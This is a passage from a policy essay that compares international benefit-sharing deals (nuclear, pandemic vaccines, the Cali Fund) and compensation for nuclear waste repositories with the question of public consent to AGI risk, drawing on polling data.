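The non-nuclear states once had a way to press these complaints, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty was to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent in return for political commitments on disarmament and the Middle East. Since then, a dissatisfied member's main threat has been to leave, which takes three months' notice and would alarm its neighbours.

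In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. Much of the oil came, sometimes late, but the reactors were years behind schedule when the deal collapsed in 2002 over American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It has been under UN sanctions since then, so leaving the treaty hurt its economy even though it got the bomb.

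Still, most of the non-proliferation bargain has held. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them within a dozen years. Technical help is unlikely to be the main reason so few countries have them. Japan and Germany rely on American protection, and most other countries never had the money or the motive to build a bomb. But the technical help programme has lasted for half a century on voluntary funds, probably in part because the nuclear powers want the other members to stay in the treaty.

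### Virus samples for vaccines

Public health laboratories around the world send influenza samples to the World Health Organization, and manufacturers use them to make vaccines. Until 2011, the countries that supplied the samples had no claim on those vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, where bird flu was killing more people than anywhere else, stopped sending its samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and expected that it could not afford or obtain that vaccine in a pandemic.

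The refusal worried rich countries, because vaccine makers need recent samples to match their vaccines to the virus. After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It commits countries to share samples promptly and gives them two benefits in return.

1. A manufacturer that wants samples of a potential pandemic virus signs a contract with WHO beforehand. A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list, which includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to makers in developing countries. GSK, Sanofi and Seqirus are among the companies that have signed. WHO has estimated the vaccine it could expect at more than 400 million doses.

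2. Companies that use WHO's influenza network together pay $28 million a year, half of what it cost to run the network when governments designed the scheme. WHO spends most of this on laboratories, surveillance and preparation in poorer countries.

The payments arrive whether or not there's a pandemic, and have brought in well over $200 million since 2012. The vaccine contracts remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. During that pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply and WHO relied on donations. It eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, though many doses came after the worst had passed.

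The United States' withdrawal from WHO, which took effect on 22 January 2026, does not cancel the contracts, because they were signed by the companies, not the American government. But a government could stop a factory on its territory from exporting vaccine during an emergency. No contract with a manufacturer can fully prevent that, although signing with companies in several countries reduces the damage.

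### COVAX

When Covid-19 arrived, no such contracts existed for coronaviruses. In 2020 WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI set up COVAX to buy vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the people in each participating country.

COVAX announced this target before it had the money or the contracts to meet it. Rich countries had begun buying directly from manufacturers by the middle of 2020, and they had secured much of the early supply by the time COVAX signed its own agreements. COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana in February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. COVAX then depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which had agreed to supply more than a billion doses. India halted most vaccine exports in March 2021, as infections surged at home, and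 did not resume them until November.

By the end of 2021 COVAX had delivered fewer than 1 billion doses, and fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine. It had delivered almost 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023. The programme probably prevented millions of deaths, far more than any other arrangement described here has achieved, but many of its doses came after most people had already caught the virus.

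Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2021. If contracts like WHO's influenza agreements had covered 20% of that production, and governments had allowed the doses to be exported, the contracts would have supplied about 2.2 billion doses, more than twice what COVAX supplied that year.

### The unfinished pandemic annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is supposed to extend the influenza model to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a targeted 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least half of that and offer WHO the rest at affordable prices. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reported that WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need, with special attention to developing countries.

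The benefit-sharing promises in the WHO pandemic agreement are not in force, because governments postponed the hardest part to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended in Geneva on 13 November 2026 without a text, though Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) quoted the Brazilian co-chair as saying there had been "significant progress". Three more rounds will take place between January and March 2027. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) noted that countries cannot sign the main agreement until they adopt the annex, and that the annex does not yet define who counts as a participating manufacturer.

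The dispute is about how far poorer countries can restrict access to pathogen samples and genetic data. In January 2020 Chinese scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus in a public database, and companies around the world began designing vaccines within days. Rich countries and the drug industry want to keep that speed. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute says that countries in the global south want "ironclad guarantees" that they will get the resulting drugs and vaccines if they share a sample or its data. Some of these countries want to put the genetic data in a database open only to users who have signed a contract with WHO.

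Both sides now accept some form of binding contract, and the African countries and the European Union have each proposed a system that includes one (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). They disagree about where laboratories should keep samples and data, on what terms others may use them, when a company's obligations begin, and how much to settle in advance. One option is to write complete standard contracts into the annex, and more than 80 countries submitted drafts of these contracts in December 2025. The other is to set minimum requirements and let WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later. Almost every regional group that spoke at the start of the September round demanded contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

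The developing countries have good reason to insist on guarantees. If WHO had to negotiate each contract after an outbreak began, it would face the same queue that COVAX did. But a closed database could delay the sharing of a genome, and any delay could lead to deaths everywhere, including in the countries that want the guarantees. Influenza may stay outside the new system, according to a note in the draft quoted by Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO*. The 2011 contracts would then presumably continue.

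### The Cali Fund

The newest of these promises also concerns genetic data. Companies use genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, many of which come from poorer countries, to design medicines, cosmetics and crops. An earlier treaty, the Nagoya Protocol, requires a company that collects a physical sample to get permission and agree on how to share the benefits, but it does not clearly cover sequences posted online. In 2024 the members of the UN biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund to close this gap, and it opened in February 2025.

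The fund asks large companies in certain industries for 1% of their profit or 0.1% of their revenue, rather than tracing individual sequences. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities. According to IISD (2025), the industries include artificial intelligence services that work with genetic data.

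Payment into the Cali Fund is voluntary. In 2025 the fund received a single contribution of $1,000 and earned $6.95 in interest, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reported that the total had reached $10,588, from five small companies, by 10 November 2026. The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. In 2025 the fund could not afford a secretariat and borrowed staff from the biodiversity convention, according to its *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026).

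The companies could afford to pay. Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026) cited an estimate that the 15 largest drug companies, which made about $161 billion in profit in 2025, would have owed $756 million at the suggested rates. That is less than half of 1% of their profit, because very profitable companies can choose to pay based on revenue instead of profit. They distributed 175 times that amount to their shareholders that year.

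Industry representatives say that the fund overlaps with existing laws and that not every medicine is developed from genetic data. Companies also want assurance that a payment will protect them from a second demand under national law, and safeguards on how the fund spends their money. Some of these are fair points, but they don't explain why the total is so close to zero. A simpler reason, given by Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris think tank, in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), is that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. No country has passed a law to encourage payment, and the United States, home to many of the largest companies, never ratified the biodiversity convention.

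This arrangement was never binding, so nobody needed to leave it. Governments meeting in Armenia in October 2026 confirmed the suggested rates but postponed other rules until 2028, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*. In the meantime, the countries where the sequences originated have little leverage, because anyone can download the data from three linked public databases, which record 34 million downloads a year, and only 16% of the sequences include their country of origin.

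### Why some promises were kept

| Promise | What recipients could withhold | Contracts signed beforehand | Source of money | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed minerals, 1982 | Recognition of a mining claim | For exploration only | A charge on mining, which has not begun | Nothing from mining |
| Nuclear energy, 1970 | Their restraint from building weapons | A treaty without sums | Voluntary, towards a yearly target | About €90 million a year in technical help |
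| Influenza, 2011 | Virus samples | Yes, with each manufacturer | A yearly charge on companies | $28 million a year; vaccine not yet needed |
| COVAX, 2020 | Nothing | Too late | Donations | Under half of the promised doses on time |
| Pandemic annex | New samples and data | Under negotiation | A share of production | Not in force |
| Cali Fund, 2025 | Nothing, as the data is public | None | Voluntary | $10,588 |

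The influenza framework is the only arrangement in the table that combines leverage, contracts signed in advance and an automatic source of money, and its payments have been the most dependable. The Cali Fund has none of these and has raised almost nothing. COVAX had no leverage but delivered many vaccine doses because donors gave it billions of dollars, though it could not make them give early. The seabed treaty included an automatic charge, which has raised nothing because it applies only to commercial mining, and none has begun. A Windfall Clause would likewise pay out only if a company made windfall profits.

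Leverage probably matters most, because it helps to produce the other two. Manufacturers had no reason to sign influenza contracts until Indonesia stopped sending samples. But countries must keep their leverage at least until the contract is signed, and they have often given it up sooner. Developing countries accepted weaker seabed terms in 1994 before the United States had joined, and the non-nuclear states made their treaty permanent before the nuclear powers had disarmed. Countries lost control of most genetic sequences when scientists put them online. People whose books and code AI companies have already trained on are in a similar position.

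## Paying communities to accept a hazard

Indonesia could withhold virus samples until it had a claim on the vaccines. A town asked to host a dangerous facility can likewise withhold its consent, if the law gives it a vote. Governments and companies have offered such towns money for decades, most often to take nuclear waste, so there is some evidence on whether payment makes people willing to live with a risk.

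### The Swiss waste survey

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss claimed that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty and makes them less willing to give. Most economists doubted this because they expected payment to add to existing goodwill. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) tested the claim by studying whether Swiss residents would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community.

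In 1993 Nagra, the company responsible for Switzerland's radioactive waste, was planning to bury some of it near Wolfenschiessen, a village of about 2,100 people in the centre of the country. That year the two economists asked 305 residents whether they would accept the repository, and 50.8% said yes. When the interviewers repeated the question and added that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, acceptance fell to 24.6%.

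The interviewers offered some respondents $2,175 a year each and others $4,350 or $6,525, but the amount made no difference to whether they accepted. They then raised the offer to as much as $8,700 for those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had displaced civic duty, which economists call crowding out. Without a payment, many residents apparently reasoned that the country's waste had to go somewhere and that their area should do its part. The payment made accepting the waste a sale instead of a public duty, and most people refused. Residents who were only holding out for a better price should have taken the higher offer. Very few said that a larger payment would mean greater danger. Of those who turned the money down, 83% said they could not be bribed.

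Solving for Pattern's blog post *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey by the same economists, in which acceptance among 206 residents fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The drop was smaller, which fits the explanation, because fewer people had been willing to accept the waste out of duty to begin with.

### Doubts about the result

The same people answered both questions, one after the other. Someone who has just agreed to take nuclear waste for the good of the country may find an offer of cash insulting, but might have reacted differently if the proposal had included the money from the start. A cleaner test would put each question to a separate group.

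A real offer of money also had a different effect from a hypothetical one. In 1994 the waste developers offered Wolfenschiessen about $3 million a year for 40 years, or nearly $4,700 a year for each of its 640 families, and roughly three-fifths of the voters at a village meeting backed the repository. But these payments came out of a long negotiation with the village, while residents in the survey were responding to a sum that parliament had already fixed.

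Evidence on crowding out from other fields is mixed. In one field experiment, payment made women less willing to give blood but had no such effect on men. Elsewhere, lotteries and other rewards have increased donations.

In a later Swiss survey, 71% of respondents agreed with rewarding the host region as long as the reward was not excessive, according to gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*. Nagra commissioned the survey in 2023, and gfs.bern interviewed 1,006 people across Switzerland and 800 more around Nördlich Lägern, the site Nagra now prefers, according to Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*. However, most Swiss people live nowhere near the site and were approving a payment to somebody else.

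The American evidence lies between these results. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationwide about a planned repository at Yucca Mountain. Offering a yearly payment did not significantly reduce opposition among the Nevadans. Their views depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and on whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. It is therefore fairly well established that money does little to persuade people who fear a hazard or distrust whoever runs it, but the evidence that money drives willing people away is weaker.

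### Places that agreed

Finland, Sweden and Canada have all found willing hosts for their most dangerous waste, the spent fuel from nuclear reactors.

Since 1987, Finnish law has given municipalities an absolute veto over hosting a nuclear facility. The waste company Posiva studied four places and applied to build a nuclear waste repository in Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. Posiva had agreed to rent a manor house from the municipality and to lend it money for a new old people's home. The local council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and parliament confirmed the decision the following year. Finland doesn't pay residents directly, but Eurajoki collects roughly €20 million a year in property tax from its nuclear sites, mostly from the reactors. That is about €2,200 for each of its roughly 9,000 inhabitants.

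The Swedish nuclear waste company SKB first looked for municipalities that would volunteer to host a repository. It left two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, after voters rejected it in referendums in 1995 and 1997. Östhammar and Oskarshamn, which both had nuclear power stations, let it drill. In 2009, before SKB had chosen between them, the company and its owners promised to invest 1.5 to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities, with three-quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. That split made the promise hard to describe as a bribe. SKB chose Östhammar, whose council approved the project by 38 votes to 7 in 2020.

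In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear industry funds, invited communities to come forward as possible hosts for a nuclear waste repository, and 22 did. They could leave at any time until they signed a final agreement. Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in north-western Ontario, signed a hosting agreement in March 2024 worth C$170 million over about 80 years, or roughly C$1,800 a year for each resident. The next month, 77% of those who voted were in favour, and the council then confirmed the town's willingness. Members of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, the Indigenous community whose territory includes the site, voted that November to continue to the next stage. The Nation said this was not approval of the repository, which it will assess under its own process. Ten days later the organisation chose the site.

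### Yucca Mountain

In 1982 the US Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several possible sites for a national nuclear waste repository. Five years later Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The same law offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if it gave up its right to object. Nevada never accepted the offer, which at first would have come to about $8 a year for each of its 1.2 million residents.

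When President George W. Bush approved Yucca Mountain as a nuclear waste site in 2002, Nevada's governor vetoed it, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode him within three months. The state kept fighting the project in court and in the Senate, where Nevada's Harry Reid became majority leader. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion, and the site has never received any waste.

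| Place | Money offered | Local decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfenschiessen, Switzerland | About $3 million a year for 40 years | Village in favour, canton against | No repository |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Property tax and a property deal | Council in favour, 20 to 7 | Posiva has built the repository |
| Östhammar, Sweden | A quarter of 1.5 to 2 billion kronor | Council in favour, 38 to 7 | Construction began in 2025 |
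| Ignace, Canada | C$170 million over about 80 years | 77% of voters, then the council | Site chosen in 2024, no licence yet |
| Yucca Mountain, United States | $10 million a year, then $20 million | Governor's veto, which Congress overrode | Abandoned |

### The power to refuse came before the money

The communities that agreed had the right to say no before they discussed money, and they could discuss it without giving up that right. These cases do not quite fit a rule of consent first and payment second, because Eurajoki and Ignace had both agreed on terms before their final votes, and people in Ignace knew the sum when they voted. In Nevada's case, Congress picked the state, then offered it money to drop its objection, and overrode the objection when Nevada refused.

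The cases also differed in ways other than procedure. Nevada was offered very little per resident, Eurajoki and Östhammar had lived with reactors for years, and trust in the authorities was probably higher in Finland and Sweden. But survey evidence also supports the importance of procedure. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that people's willingness to host an unwanted facility depended largely on the risk and economic effects they expected. Including whether residents accepted the rules for choosing the site improved the predictions, and residents accepted the rules they thought were fair.

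The result of a vote also depends on who counts as the community. Wolfenschiessen wanted the Swiss repository, but the surrounding canton of Nidwalden voted against it in 1995 and 2002. After the two defeats, the federal government removed the cantonal veto from the law, according to Swissinfo's *Will nuclear waste ever be as welcome in Switzerland*. Swiss citizens are now due to vote nationwide on the new site. Ebnöther, a member of a local observers' group, told Swissinfo that he expects most voters to be glad the repository will not be near their own homes.

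The Canadian site is outside Ignace's boundaries, about 40 kilometres away. Another Indigenous community, Eagle Lake First Nation, went to court because the organisation refused to treat it as a host. A developer that can choose which community to ask can usually find one that agrees, and people living just outside that community may share the risk without being paid.

### How far the comparison reaches

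When Malå voted no, the waste went elsewhere and Malå was safe from it. A country that rejected AGI would not be protected in this way, because an accident in California or Shenzhen could still kill its people. Most American voters want their own communities to refuse data centres, which would spare them the noise and higher electricity bills but not the risk from whatever the companies train elsewhere.

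Ignace residents who oppose the repository out of fear can move away. Moving may be expensive and painful, but having the option makes majority rule easier to justify. Dissenters could not move away from AGI if a global majority chose to build it, so the consent objection is harder to answer for AGI than for any waste site.

The Swiss appeal to duty also works badly for AI. A village that takes nuclear waste helps to solve an existing national problem, and refusing leaves the waste in temporary stores, where it is arguably more dangerous. An AGI developer would be asking the public to bear a danger that does not exist yet and that the developer itself would create. Its best reply is that disease and poverty already exist too, and that Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day are the equivalent of the waste. People who accept this may already be willing to bear some risk without payment. If crowding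 out is real, a cash offer could put some of them off, especially if it came from a company that stood to make trillions.

Some siting practices could carry over to AI. Sweden's nuclear waste fund, which the industry pays into, gave municipalities money to hire their own experts, regardless of what they later decided. AI developers could pay for independent reviewers on the same terms. Before discussing what the public should receive, they could also promise to respect a public body's answer. The promises made so far resemble the offer to Nevada, except that most of the people exposed to the risk have no veto to give up.

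### What people say about AI's risks

Surveys show roughly where people would start the negotiation, though they cannot replace a vote. Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Australians thought AI's risks to society outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, compared with 52% and 45% in 2024. The result depends on how pollsters ask. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) found that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, even though the group campaigns for tighter rules.

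The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported on an October 2026 poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. In the poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, while 33% saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction. But respondents split 50% to 49% on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. So some people think AI benefits them and still consider it bad for society, and a personal payment might not change their minds.

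Most Americans want AI development to slow down. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, found that 55% thought slowing it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When asked which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults, found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

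These questions cover AI in general, from chatbots to lethal machines. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) asked 2,000 US adults about much more capable systems, after giving them short definitions. 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it built as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its definitions may have influenced the answers, though the result is consistent with the independent polls.

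People make safety a condition of going ahead with AI. University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of the 933 Australians the university surveyed expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The university puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, and says expert estimates of the risk from AI are at least 4,000 times higher. At the American value of a statistical life, compensation for a one-in-30-million risk of death would be about 33 cents, so compensation would hardly matter if AI were as safe as these people want.

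Americans also disagree about who should negotiate for them. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, reported by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, just ahead of national government agencies, but neither has a mandate to accept a payment on the public's behalf.

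None of these questions offers the respondent anything in return for the risk. The web page *Should we build ASI* comes closer by describing an imaginary global vote on artificial superintelligence. A yes vote brings a 90% chance of a world without disease, where people live as long as they like and everyone is richer than the richest person today, and a 10% chance that everybody dies. By Jones's calculation, even the most cautious person he considered should accept a risk of up to about 27% for unlimited wealth and a doubled lifespan. If most people voted no, the formulas would be leaving out something voters care about, possibly the same thing that made Swiss villagers refuse $8,700 a year.

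It is unclear whether anyone has run a proper version of the Swiss survey for AI, though one would be easy to design. Pollsters could describe a 1% risk of catastrophe to three random groups and ask whether development should continue. They would offer the first group nothing, tell the second that everyone alive would receive $31, about what Anthropic and its staff have pledged per person, and tell the third that everyone would receive $17,000. If support were lowest in the $31 group, a small pledge would be worse than none at winning consent.
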